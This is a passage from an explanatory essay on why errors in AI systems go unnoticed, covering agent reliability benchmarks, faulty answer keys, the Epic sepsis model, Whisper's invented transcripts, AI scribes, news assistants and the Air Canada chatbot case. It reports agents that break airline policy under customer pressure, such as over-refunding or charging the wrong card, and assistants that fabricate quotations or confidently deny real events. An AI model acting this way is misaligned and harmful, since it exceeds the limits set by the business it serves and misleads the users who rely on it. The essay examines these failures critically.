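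Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, which cover a narrow range of work, and only one set of supporting software for each, though that software can change how an agent behaves. They also acknowledge relying on a language model to judge safety violations. They turned off deliberate randomness in the models' word choices where they could, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than the ones tested.

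By the rule of three, an agent that completed all 26 customer service tasks without a serious violation could still commit one on up to about 11 per cent of such tasks. Repeating each task five times helps less than testing five times as many tasks, because the repeats are not independent. The researchers argue that nobody can yet estimate a general agent's failure rate in the engineering sense, and they don't claim to have done so, because nobody has specified the range of tasks it will be given or agreed on what counts as a failure.

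### Do better models become reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy, because current models are far from perfect and two models with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept that a perfect model wouldn't need the separate measurement, since a model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Under their formula, the case for measuring consistency separately weakens as accuracy rises. At 50 per cent accuracy, the consistency score can be anything from 0 to 1. In the long run, it can't fall below 0.64 at 90 per cent accuracy, or below 0.96 at 99 per cent.

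The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 follows the same pattern. Some later results suggest that consistency can improve quickly from one model to the next. Astra solved 34.5 per cent of the game-programming tasks in *CUA-SWE* (2026) on all three attempts, compared with 3.4 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The percentages fit a set of 29 tasks, which would mean ten tasks for Astra and one for Sol. Astra solved 18 tasks at least once and Sol nine, so Astra was also much more likely to repeat a success.

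Results were less encouraging in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which gave seven models, including Astra and Opus 5.5, five attempts at each of 100 changes to large software projects. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit on all five attempts. The researchers had chosen tasks that current models found hard, so the models are more reliable on ordinary programming than this figure suggests. Together with the auditing results, though, it shows that the leading models are still far from the point where the objection would hold.

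A system's consistency in a clean test may also matter less than how it performs in messier conditions. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared clean versions of tasks with versions that included hazards in the agent's surroundings. The five models that did best on the clean versions saw their scores fall from 92.9 to 46.3 per cent on the versions with hazards. This suggests that the near-perfect robustness scores in the earlier study reflected mild tests, as Rabanser and colleagues had suspected.

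The agent failed most of the lost tasks on all four attempts, so neither retrying nor greater consistency would have recovered them. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93 per cent of the clean tasks on the first attempt, but only 44 per cent of the hazardous ones even with four attempts. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on the clean tasks but first on the hazardous ones, so a buyer who relied on the clean scores would have passed it over.

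## Why do errors stay hidden from developers?

Developers can count a system's errors only if someone checks its outputs against correct answers. Often nobody looks at the outputs, or the developers don't have correct answers to compare them with, so a system can make errors for years while its measured performance looks good.

### Outcomes that nobody records

A developer learns how an output turned out only if someone used it or checked it. If the clinic sends its noisiest recordings to an interpreter, its records will show how well the recogniser handles clear speech but not how it would have handled those recordings. Samani and Atkeson point out that improvements can also go unnoticed when a system rarely uses a weak model.

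Hospitals have had this problem with a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, an American medical records software company, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic had built and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters.

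Epic's documents reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert setting, the model caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases and 12 per cent of its alerts were correct, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. According to NHLBI, a US government health institute, the model missed 1,709 cases, even though it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all stays.

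In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that they and Epic defined sepsis and its onset differently, and that Epic relied on billing codes. Epic had not miscalculated, but a billing code shows that the hospital charged for treating sepsis and is a poor guide to when the illness began. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a model can score well by relying on their decisions, even though its warnings then come too late to be much use. Testing on more patients would not have exposed this, since Epic would have judged them all by the same definition.

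Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can train on its own patients using a clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. Epic had claimed 0.83 to 0.86, so its figures were fairly accurate this time. But when each hospital set the alert threshold to catch 60 per cent of cases, between 74 and 87 per cent of the patients flagged did not have sepsis. Epic said in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations still used the original model.

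Even the new study could record only some outcomes. It counts a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered a laboratory culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected is therefore recorded as not having it, and if the model raised an alert, the study would score that correct alert as a false alarm. The opposite error can also occur, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order the tests and drugs that later confirm it. Wong and colleagues thought this had probably not distorted their results much, since recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same when the hospitals switched models.

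The 60 per cent figure also leaves out patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. These patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model gave no usable warning for any of them, it caught about 42 per cent of all cases there (0.60 × 0.70).

### What an average leaves out

A developer who looks only at the average error can miss rare large errors, even when the records are complete. If a robot's position estimates are off by 1 centimetre 99 times and by 1 metre once, the average error is only about 2 centimetres. Samani and Atkeson warn that the Kalman filter, a common method of combining such estimates, gives the rare large error the same weight as an ordinary one.

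For agents, the usual average is the pass rate, or the share of tasks passed. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists errors that agents made while handling customer service for a simulated airline. Gemini 2.0 Flash refunded $200 when the rules allowed $100. Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000. A pass rate counts each of these errors as one failed task, just as it would if the agent had given up.

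Two agents with similar pass rates can carry very different risks. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the logs of agents on the same airline tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo passed all five attempts on about the same share of tasks, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in when a customer pressed for something the airline's policy forbade. That comparison used only 13 tasks, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

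An average can also hide poor results for one group. In *Taxi* (2026), four agents judged whether 2,737 warnings from code-scanning software were genuine. All four were wrong about the same 574 warnings, or 21 per cent. Nearly half of those came from one software project, where all four were wrong about 33 per cent of the warnings, compared with 16 per cent elsewhere. That project's maintainers would get much worse results than the overall figure suggests.

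Developers find a group with unexpectedly poor results only if they think to look for it. Wong and colleagues compared the new sepsis model's results by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no such group after accounting for how common sepsis was in each. The differences between hospitals were larger. The alert threshold that caught 60 per cent of cases was 14 out of 100 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected.

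### Faults that hide each other

When a later component compensates for an earlier one's errors, the final output can look acceptable although both components have faults. Suppose the clinic's doctors dictate 1,000 prescriptions for the medicine, 900 for 15 milligrams and 100 for 50. The recogniser writes "fifty" for 200 of the 900 smaller doses and gets all the larger ones right. A developer trains the language model on notes that doctors have corrected. In those notes, the doctors changed "fifty" to 15 two times out of three, so the model learns to change it every time.

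This cuts the errors from 200 to 100. All 100 now affect patients with the more serious illness, who get less than a third of the dose they need. Later, the clinic buys a better recogniser that mishears only 20 of the smaller doses.

| Wrong doses per 1,000 | Language model changes "fifty" to 15 | Language model keeps the dose |
|---|---|---|
| Old recogniser | 100 | 200 |
| New recogniser | 100 | 20 |

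A developer who looks only at finished notes would see no benefit from the new recogniser. If she instead corrected the language model and kept the old recogniser, errors would double. She would probably reverse either change after testing it alone, although making both would remove 80 per cent of the errors.

Developers can keep a component's errors visible by saving its output before another component changes it. In the Blocksworld study, GPT-4 and its checker together produced 88 valid plans, and only the saved first drafts showed that GPT-4 alone got 40 right. For robots with a safety filter, Samani and Atkeson recommend recording each command before the filter acts, because otherwise a model that keeps issuing dangerous commands looks safe.

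### Changes after the test

Test results stop being valid when conditions change. Pan and colleagues list several changes that can undermine an otherwise capable model, including an updated document collection, a changed tool and an overly broad permission. The model's developer may not control or hear about any of these changes.

The clinic's system could start making errors even if nobody changed the software and every component worked as it did in the test. Suppose the pharmacy switches from 5-milligram tablets to 10-milligram ones. The program that compares the dose with the tablet count would still accept "15 mg, three tablets", but the patient would now take 30 milligrams.

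Test sets also go out of date. Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that more than half of the tasks in Online Mind2Web, a benchmark in which agents use real websites, changed in some way within a year. If an agent's score falls over that year, the agent may have got worse, or the sites may have changed so that the recorded answers no longer apply.

When several things change at once, it can be hard to tell which one caused a difference in performance. Samani and Atkeson describe a system in which language models controlled a 3D printer. When its developers moved it to a new printer, the models also received different documentation, so either change could have affected performance.

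Developers can detect gradual change by giving old results less weight. If each outcome counts 1 per cent less than the one after it, the estimated error rate depends on the equivalent of about 100 recent outcomes. The estimate responds fairly quickly to a decline in accuracy, but 100 outcomes without an error are only enough to conclude that the error rate is below about 3 per cent. A clinic that needs to detect a rise from one wrong dose in 10,000 to one in 1,000 would need a much longer record, and would notice the change later.

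### When the answer key is wrong

Developers often score outputs automatically against a list of correct answers, and that list can contain errors. *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (2026) gives an example from a set of science problems. The answer key listed the probability of two events both happening as 0.9, which is impossible because one of them had a 0.5 chance of happening. The model's correct answer, 0.4, was therefore scored as wrong.

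Some widely used tests contain many errors. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Kirgis and colleagues audited the same 50 tasks before they knew of that work and found 25 faulty ones. Nine had answers that conflicted with the airline's written policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

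When Kirgis and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that agents passed in all five attempts rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. These figures imply that agents passed only about 1.6 per cent of the faulty tasks in all five attempts. Rabanser and colleagues note that a wrong answer key also makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident.

The audit by Kirgis and colleagues examined only failed runs, so it was better at finding keys that reject right answers than keys that accept wrong ones. Both kinds of faulty key appear in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a customer who cancelled two reservations and asked what her other flights would cost. The agent correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708, but the key required $1,628, which included flights she had asked to cancel. *Veritas* (2026) found 24 airline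 tasks with the opposite fault. In these tasks, the right response leaves the database unchanged, so the grader can't distinguish an agent that handled the request properly from one that did nothing.

Careful review before release doesn't remove all the errors. Three experts independently reviewed each of the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. One test, for example, failed any solution that didn't contain a function called "get_annotation", a name that didn't appear in the problem description.

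That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16 per cent of the set. If they were all impossible to solve from their descriptions, no model could score above about 84 per cent without having been trained on the solutions. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, but some of that came from memorisation. The training data of every model OpenAI tested included some of the problems or solutions, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The faulty tests lowered scores and the leaked solutions raised them, so the scores measured programming ability poorly.

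OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks for review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 to be. The best reported pass rate was 80.3 per cent, or about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right, at most 482 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some tests accepted incomplete work.

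OpenAI has an interest in finding faults that lowered its own models' scores, although it also published evidence against those models. A bigger limitation is that neither audit closely examined a random sample of tasks, so the share of faulty tasks among the rest is unknown. *SALUS* (2026) gives a better estimate for BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn ordinary questions into database queries. Reviewers checked 200 randomly chosen tasks out of 1,534 and found errors in 68, or 34 per cent. Allowing for sampling error, the share in the full set is probably between 27 and 41 per cent. BIRD's maintainers later revised the benchmark but changed only 21 of the 68.

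New test sets have similar problems. Reviewers of *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) corrected 101 of its 580 tasks before release. A company's private test set may be worse than a public benchmark because fewer outsiders examine it.

Errors in the answer key matter more as systems improve. Suppose the clinic's system gets 2 per cent of notes wrong and the key is wrong about another 5 per cent. The test would show a 7 per cent error rate, and five of every seven apparent errors would come from the key. If the developer halved the system's real error rate, the measured rate would fall only to 6 per cent.

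### What developers can do about it

The clinic should save the recording, transcript, summary and Spanish note for each case, along with the version of every component. If a patient later reports a wrong dose, the developer can find the step that introduced the error. These recordings are sensitive, so the clinic would need patients' consent and strict limits on access. Kirgis and colleagues suggest similar restrictions, along with anonymisation, for sharing the records of agents.

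The clinic should also keep checking random notes against the recordings. When the system and the answer key disagree, someone should check both. They should also check a few cases where the two agree, because both may have the same wrong answer.

The clinic can report errors separately for each doctor, medicine and type of visit, with the number of notes beside each rate. A group with no errors in 30 notes could still have a true error rate close to 10 per cent, so small groups need extra samples.

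After any change, the developer should retest the changed component and the whole chain on the same inputs. The hospitals in the 2026 sepsis study used the new model for alerts while the old one calculated scores in the background, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. The clinic could similarly run its old recogniser in the background for a few weeks and check every note where the two versions give different doses. This wouldn't reveal errors that both versions make.

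### Estimating how many errors remain

Even a careful review misses some errors, and a method called capture-recapture can estimate how many. Biologists use it to count animals by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

Suppose two reviewers read the same batch of notes without consulting each other. The first finds 40 errors and the second finds 30, with 20 errors on both lists. The second reviewer therefore found half of the first reviewer's errors. If she also found half of all the errors in the batch, her 30 must be half of the total:

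estimated total = (40 × 30) ÷ 20 = 60

Together, the reviewers found 50 different errors (40 + 30 − 20), so about 10 remain unfound.

This assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to find an error the first reviewer found than one the first reviewer missed. In practice, both reviewers tend to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose a batch contains 50 easy errors, of which each reviewer finds 80 per cent, and 50 hard ones, of which each finds 10 per cent. Each reviewer will find about 45 errors, and about 32 or 33 will be on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 62, which implies that about five errors remain undetected, when more than 40 do.

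Two audits of τ-bench's airline tasks found 25 and 24 faulty tasks, with 20 in common, so the estimated total is 30. Together they found 29, which would leave about one undiscovered. But the method also assumes that every flagged task really is faulty. Some of the nine tasks that only one team flagged may reflect disagreement about what counts as a fault, rather than an oversight by the other team.

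Language models can review far more notes than people can, but they break both assumptions. When Kirgis and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check the same 50 tasks, the models flagged 35 and 33, with 29 in common. The formula would give about 40 faulty tasks from those counts, but the researchers' manual check had found 25, so the models probably flagged many sound tasks. In *Taxi*, all four agents were wrong about the same warning 574 times, compared with about 120 if their errors had been independent. Someone who used those agents as reviewers and assumed independence would greatly underestimate how many errors all four had missed.

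Reviewers who look for different things can make the estimate too high instead. If one checks only doses and the other only grammar, their lists will hardly overlap, and the formula will give a huge number of remaining errors. The clinic's reviewers should therefore look for the same kinds of error but be as unlikely as possible to miss the same ones. At least one of them has to listen to the doctor, because two people who read only the English summary and the Spanish note would both accept "50 mg", and the estimate would miss that error.

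## Why do ordinary users fail to notice errors?

*Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (2022) points out that everyday users of translation programs usually understand only the original or only the translation, because they turn to a program when they aren't fluent in one of the languages. The clinic's patient can read her Spanish note but doesn't know what the doctor said, and the doctor can't read the Spanish to check it.

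A translation is fluent if it reads well, and adequate if it keeps the meaning of the original. A patient who receives a translated note can judge its fluency from the note alone, but to judge its adequacy she would have to compare it with the doctor's words. "Tome 50 mg cada mañana con comida" is good Spanish even if the dose is wrong, so she has no reason to suspect an error.

People often take fluency as a sign of accuracy, but a language model can write a sentence with the wrong number as fluently as one with the right number. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which fluent wording made unreliable translations look reliable.

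### A test with museum visitors

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, ran an experiment at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C. The 452 participants helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum to find something she had lost. They each read four short Spanish messages about places she had been, along with English translations. For each message, they rated the translation as correct, unclear or problematic, chose which of two pictures showed the place, and said how confident they were. After each choice, they learned whether it was right.

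The first and last translations were correct, and the second and third contained errors. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three kinds of error. One group saw awkward English that still indicated the right picture, such as "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase" for a message about a stringed instrument. Another group saw translations that changed the meaning but did not affect the choice of picture.

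The last group saw mistranslations that suggested the wrong picture. In one message, the woman said she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the translation was "Write letters and signs of many languages." The right picture showed a floor with foreign characters on it, and the wrong one showed a wall of sticky notes about favourite foreign words.

| Participants' Spanish | Number of people | Noticed awkward English | Noticed changed meaning | Chose worse after misleading translations |
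|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | No | No | Yes |
| Some | 353 | Yes | No | Yes |
| High | 36 | Yes | Yes | No |

"Noticed" here means that a group rated the faulty translations clearly lower than the correct ones. People who did not know Spanish missed the changes of meaning, as expected. They also missed the awkward English, which is more surprising because English speakers had spotted it when the researchers tried out the sentences beforehand. Perhaps the people without Spanish assumed that the original message was strange too. Their group had only about 21 people for each kind of error, so the experiment could have missed a modest ability to notice errors.

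The result for people who knew some Spanish is more worrying, and it comes from a much larger group. They could tell when the English was bad, and they could see the Spanish original. They still rated fluent mistranslations about as highly as correct translations, and chose the wrong picture as a result. Knowing a little of a language may make people think they have checked the translation.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that many people relied on the translations because they had no other way to decide, not because they were sure the translations were right. Consistent with this, people who knew less Spanish were less confident in their choices. But nobody's confidence fell noticeably when the translation was wrong, so people could not have used their doubts to tell which answers to distrust. Participants who met misleading errors were more likely to say they had compared the English with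 the Spanish, but this didn't help unless they knew Spanish well.

The task made some of this reliance unavoidable. Participants had to choose a picture, and they couldn't ask a Spanish speaker or decline to answer. Following the translation was a reasonable guess for someone who knew no Spanish. By contrast, a traveller with a doubtful translation of a train announcement can at least look at what the other passengers are doing.

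Being misled by a translation error also made people very slightly less willing to use the translator again. At the end, they rated their willingness on a five-point scale. Those who had been misled averaged 2.90, compared with 3.00 for those whose translations contained errors that changed the meaning harmlessly. The difference was statistically significant, but nobody checked whether it changed anyone's later behaviour.

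The group that saw awkward English averaged 2.81, so clumsy but harmless wording put people off at least as much as being misled did. A developer who improves only a translator's fluency may therefore remove the main thing that makes its users careful. Unlike most users, the museum's visitors found out within seconds that they had chosen wrongly. If the clinic's patient feels ill after a week on the wrong dose, she may well blame her illness rather than the dose.

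### Transcripts with sentences nobody said

Speech recognisers can also write fluent text that has no basis in the recording. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, on 13,140 recordings of about ten seconds each. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language difficulty that often follows a stroke. The researchers transcribed the recordings with Whisper once in April and once in May 2023, then looked for passages that differed between the two transcripts, because Whisper tended to invent something different each time.

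In one recording, a person said "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript added a sentence about softened butter in a large mixing bowl, and the second added one about dipping sticks in egg wash. Either sentence would look like part of a recipe to a user who saw only one transcript. Comparing two transcripts of each recording revealed invented text for 1.4 per cent of the recordings. The true share was probably higher, because this method missed any invention that was the same in both transcripts.

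The researchers classed 38 per cent of the transcripts containing invented text as harmful, because they contained violence, false facts about people, or false claims to authority. One speaker, describing a picture, said that a firefighter or some other rescuer was coming. Whisper added that at least one worker had "sustained critical shock". Koenecke and colleagues contrast such inventions with ordinary mishearings, like "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins", which a reader can easily work out. The two kinds of error can have a similar effect on the word error rate.

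Speakers with aphasia were silent for longer, and the transcripts of 1.7 per cent of their recordings contained invented text, compared with 1.2 per cent for other speakers. Someone who has trouble speaking may also find it harder to convince an official that the transcript is wrong.

Whisper improved during 2023. When the researchers reran the 187 affected recordings in December, Whisper invented text for only 12 of them. Random variation between runs can't fully explain the drop, because the published counts imply that when Whisper invented text for a recording in one of the spring runs, it also did so in the other about 80 per cent of the time.

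Whisper still invents text, however, especially when nobody is speaking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which a later version of Whisper wrote text for 40 per cent of recordings without speech. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured a rate of 87 per cent for the same version on another set of recordings without speech, and reduced it to 27 per cent by adjusting the model's internal signals (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*). These rates depend on which sounds the testers choose and do not apply to ordinary conversation, but they matter for the clinic if its recorder keeps running while the doctor examines the patient in silence.

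*Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested four different recognisers on a collection of noises and found that they wrote text for between 25 and 36 per cent of the files. Koenecke and colleagues had believed that only OpenAI's Whisper invented text, because recognisers from five other companies invented none on the 187 recordings. But they had selected those recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison favoured the other recognisers.

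Faults may also spread from one product to another. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) warns that developers have trained other recognisers on Whisper's transcripts. These recognisers don't necessarily inherit its faults. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cites evidence that one of them, Distil-Whisper, invents less than the original on long recordings. *Calm-Whisper* also claims that reviewers can usually recognise and remove inventions within speech. They seem likely to catch "Thank you for watching" in a medical history, but much less likely to catch an invented injury.

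### Medical notes

AI scribes can also invent or omit information when they turn the transcript into a note. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study in which clinicians examined 12,999 sentences from such notes. They judged that 1.47 per cent had no basis in the consultation, and that 44 per cent of those could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment. If each note had 20 sentences and the inventions were spread evenly, about one note in four would contain an invention and one in eight a serious one. The study also found an omission rate of 3.45 per cent. Omissions are harder to notice because the reader has no suspicious sentence to look at.

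AI-written medical notes often look better than a busy doctor's own. *For the record*, a review written mainly for dentists, reports that they score well for organisation and thoroughness, and that reviewers often prefer them. It also reports that they can contain omissions and invented details serious enough to change a patient's care.

Readers can miss a plausible error more easily than a nonsensical one. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Dutch cardiologists report that their AI scribe turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care), which any Dutch reader would notice. The scribe also wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had talked about a past cancer, and a family doctor who received the letter might believe it.

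Patients can correct some errors that other readers can't. According to *Beyond human ears*, the errors AI scribes make include recording examinations that never took place, and a patient would know that nobody had listened to her chest. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that used video as well as sound got 46 of 2,160 details wrong. Nine of these were dates of birth, and one was a prawn allergy recorded as no known allergies. A patient who read her record would probably spot either mistake, but she might not notice that the scribe had written 160 milligrams for a 145-milligram medicine.

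The evidence on doses is mixed. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for family doctors and found omissions in all of them, but no errors in names or numbers. A clinic study, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, reports that the scribe rarely invented or omitted information. The clinicians checked their own notes, so any error they overlooked counted as correct.

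### Answers about the news

Someone who asks an AI assistant about the news usually doesn't know the answer and may read only the assistant's fluent summary. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) with the BBC. In it, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers to 30 common questions in May and June 2025.

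Forty-five per cent of the answers had at least one significant problem, though not all of these problems were factual errors. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31 per cent of answers, including some that gave no sources and some whose links didn't support the claims. Twenty per cent had significant problems with accuracy, and all four assistants were close to that figure. Gemini had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, about twice the rate of the others, mostly because of poor sourcing.

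An attentive reader could have noticed some of the errors. Copilot, for example, stated that Francis was the current Pope and also gave the date of his death. But even an attentive reader could not have seen that the claim that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford came from a 2006 BBC article. Perplexity gave three quotations about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, but it had altered one, and the BBC's journalists could not find the other two anywhere.

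The assistants rarely admitted that they didn't know, declining to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. When one broadcaster asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini denied that it had happened and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station after a planned stay of eight days. A less confident user might have accepted Gemini's denial.

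The broadcasters have a stake in the subject because assistants take readers away from them, and their journalists knew, or could easily have guessed, which assistant had written each answer. They also asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' reporting where possible, which most people don't do. The assistants have changed since then too. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51 to 37 per cent in six months, although the two rounds used slightly different methods.

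A bigger limitation here is that the study measured how often journalists found errors, not how often ordinary readers missed them. Surveys give some indirect evidence. In BBC research cited by the EBU, just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. In an American survey, only 24 per cent of people who got news from chatbots found it easy to tell what was true.

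### A refund that didn't exist

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot wrote that the airline offered reduced fares after a death in the family, and that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The second statement was wrong, because the airline didn't accept claims after the journey.

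Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied for the refund within a week. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, describes months of emails before an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Moffatt had also phoned the airline on the first day to ask how large the discount would be. There is no evidence that anyone on that call mentioned when customers had to apply, and Moffatt had no reason to ask, having just read the chatbot's answer.

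Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. This seems fair. Checking takes time, and few people will do it when a source they trust gives them a clear answer.

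People also overlook errors in polished documents written by other people. The tribunal that awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages made two arithmetic errors that anyone could find with a calculator. It gave the total paid as $1,630.36, although the two fares add up to $1,640.36, and it overstated one of the reduced fares by $10. By its own figures, Moffatt should have received $670.88.

The airline didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model, but that made no difference to the customer.

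### Back-translation and question tables

Designers have tried several ways to help users who can't check an output directly. For translation, the oldest is to have a program translate the result back into the user's language, which is called back-translation. The doctor would see "Take 50 mg every morning with food" and could notice the wrong dose. This helps her because she knows what she meant, but an English version of the note would not help the patient.

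*Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021) studied people who wrote in English for translation into Czech and Estonian. Those who saw a back-translation became more confident in the result, but their translations were no better. As a safety feature, back-translation therefore makes users less careful without removing any errors.

Back-translation can hide a mistake if the second program reverses the first one's error. Suppose a program translates a doctor's label into Spanish but leaves the English word "once" from "once a day" unchanged. In Spanish, "once" means eleven. A program that translates the label back into English might copy the word, and the doctor would see the sentence she expected.

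A newer trial was more encouraging. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked people who knew only one of the languages to decide whether a translation was good enough to share. They decided first without help and then with one of four aids:

| Aid | Did decisions improve? |
|---|---|
| Highlights on suspected errors | No significant improvement |
| Written explanation of the quality from a language model | Yes |
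| Back-translation | Yes, more than with explanations |
| Table of questions and answers | Yes, with the largest gains |

The table of questions helps the user compare the content of the original and the translation. For the clinic, one row might show the question "How much medicine should the patient take?" with the answers "15 mg" from the doctor's recording and "50 mg" from the note. The software would have to use the recording, because the English summary already contains the wrong dose. Users rated these tables the most helpful aid and the least tiring to use.

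Since everyone decided twice, some of the improvement might have come from having a second look. But the people who got highlights also had a second look, and their decisions didn't improve significantly, so the other aids probably helped.

The two trials got different results for back-translation partly because they measured different things. Users in the older trial had to end up with a better translation, while those in the newer one only had to accept or reject the translation they were given. Someone who can't read Czech may be able to tell that a sentence is wrong without knowing how to fix it. Translation programs also changed a great deal between 2021 and 2025. Xiao and colleagues note that nobody yet knows whether question tables would help with a task like theirs, where people had to act on the content of a message.

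### Warnings, confidence scores and links

A program can also warn the user that a translation may be poor. Savoldi and colleagues cite research from 2010 in which people disliked having doubtful translations withheld and preferred a warning. But a warning is only useful if people know what to do next, and someone who can't read Spanish gains little from a red line under a Spanish word. This may be why the highlights in the newer trial failed.

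There is weaker evidence that showing users a system's confidence helps them notice errors. Savoldi and colleagues report that ordinary users find numerical quality scores hard to interpret. They consider uncertainty expressed in words more promising because it can make people rely less on a language model's answers, though the effect depends on the exact wording. A score also has to be informative to help users, and as earlier sections showed, a model's stated confidence often isn't.

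Links to sources let users check an answer against the original, but a link may not support the claim, and users may not follow it. When Gemini answered a question about Elon Musk for Radio France, the link it gave for a Radio France programme led to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information. When ChatGPT named the wrong Pope, one of its links went to a Wikipedia page about a Finnish broadcaster. Several EBU members thought long lists of sources made answers look more authoritative than they were.

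Air Canada's chatbot linked the words "bereavement fares" in its message to the page with the correct rule, and the airline pointed this out when Moffatt complained. The decision doesn't record whether Moffatt opened the link. One case can't show how often people follow links, but this one shows that a correct source one click away is not enough to prevent a costly mistake. If the chatbot had displayed the sentence about completed travel directly under its answer, the contradiction would have been hard to miss.

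None of these aids would help the clinic's patient much, because she knows no English and has no original to compare with the note. She needs information she can use by herself. If the note kept the tablet count, she could see that the count didn't match the dose. She would then need a phone number that a Spanish speaker answers. Otherwise she would have to guess between the two doses, much as the museum visitors guessed between two pictures.

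## Does a human reviewer catch the errors?

Unlike the patient, the clinic's doctor knows what she said and can read the English summary, so the clinic might ask her to approve each summary before the software translates it. She has approved several hundred correct ones this month. The next one gives the wrong dose: "Take 50 mg every morning with food". She would catch the error if she compared the number with what she remembers saying. But 50 mg is a normal dose for a more serious illness, and another patient is waiting, so she might just glance at the summary and approve it.

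### Bainbridge's ironies

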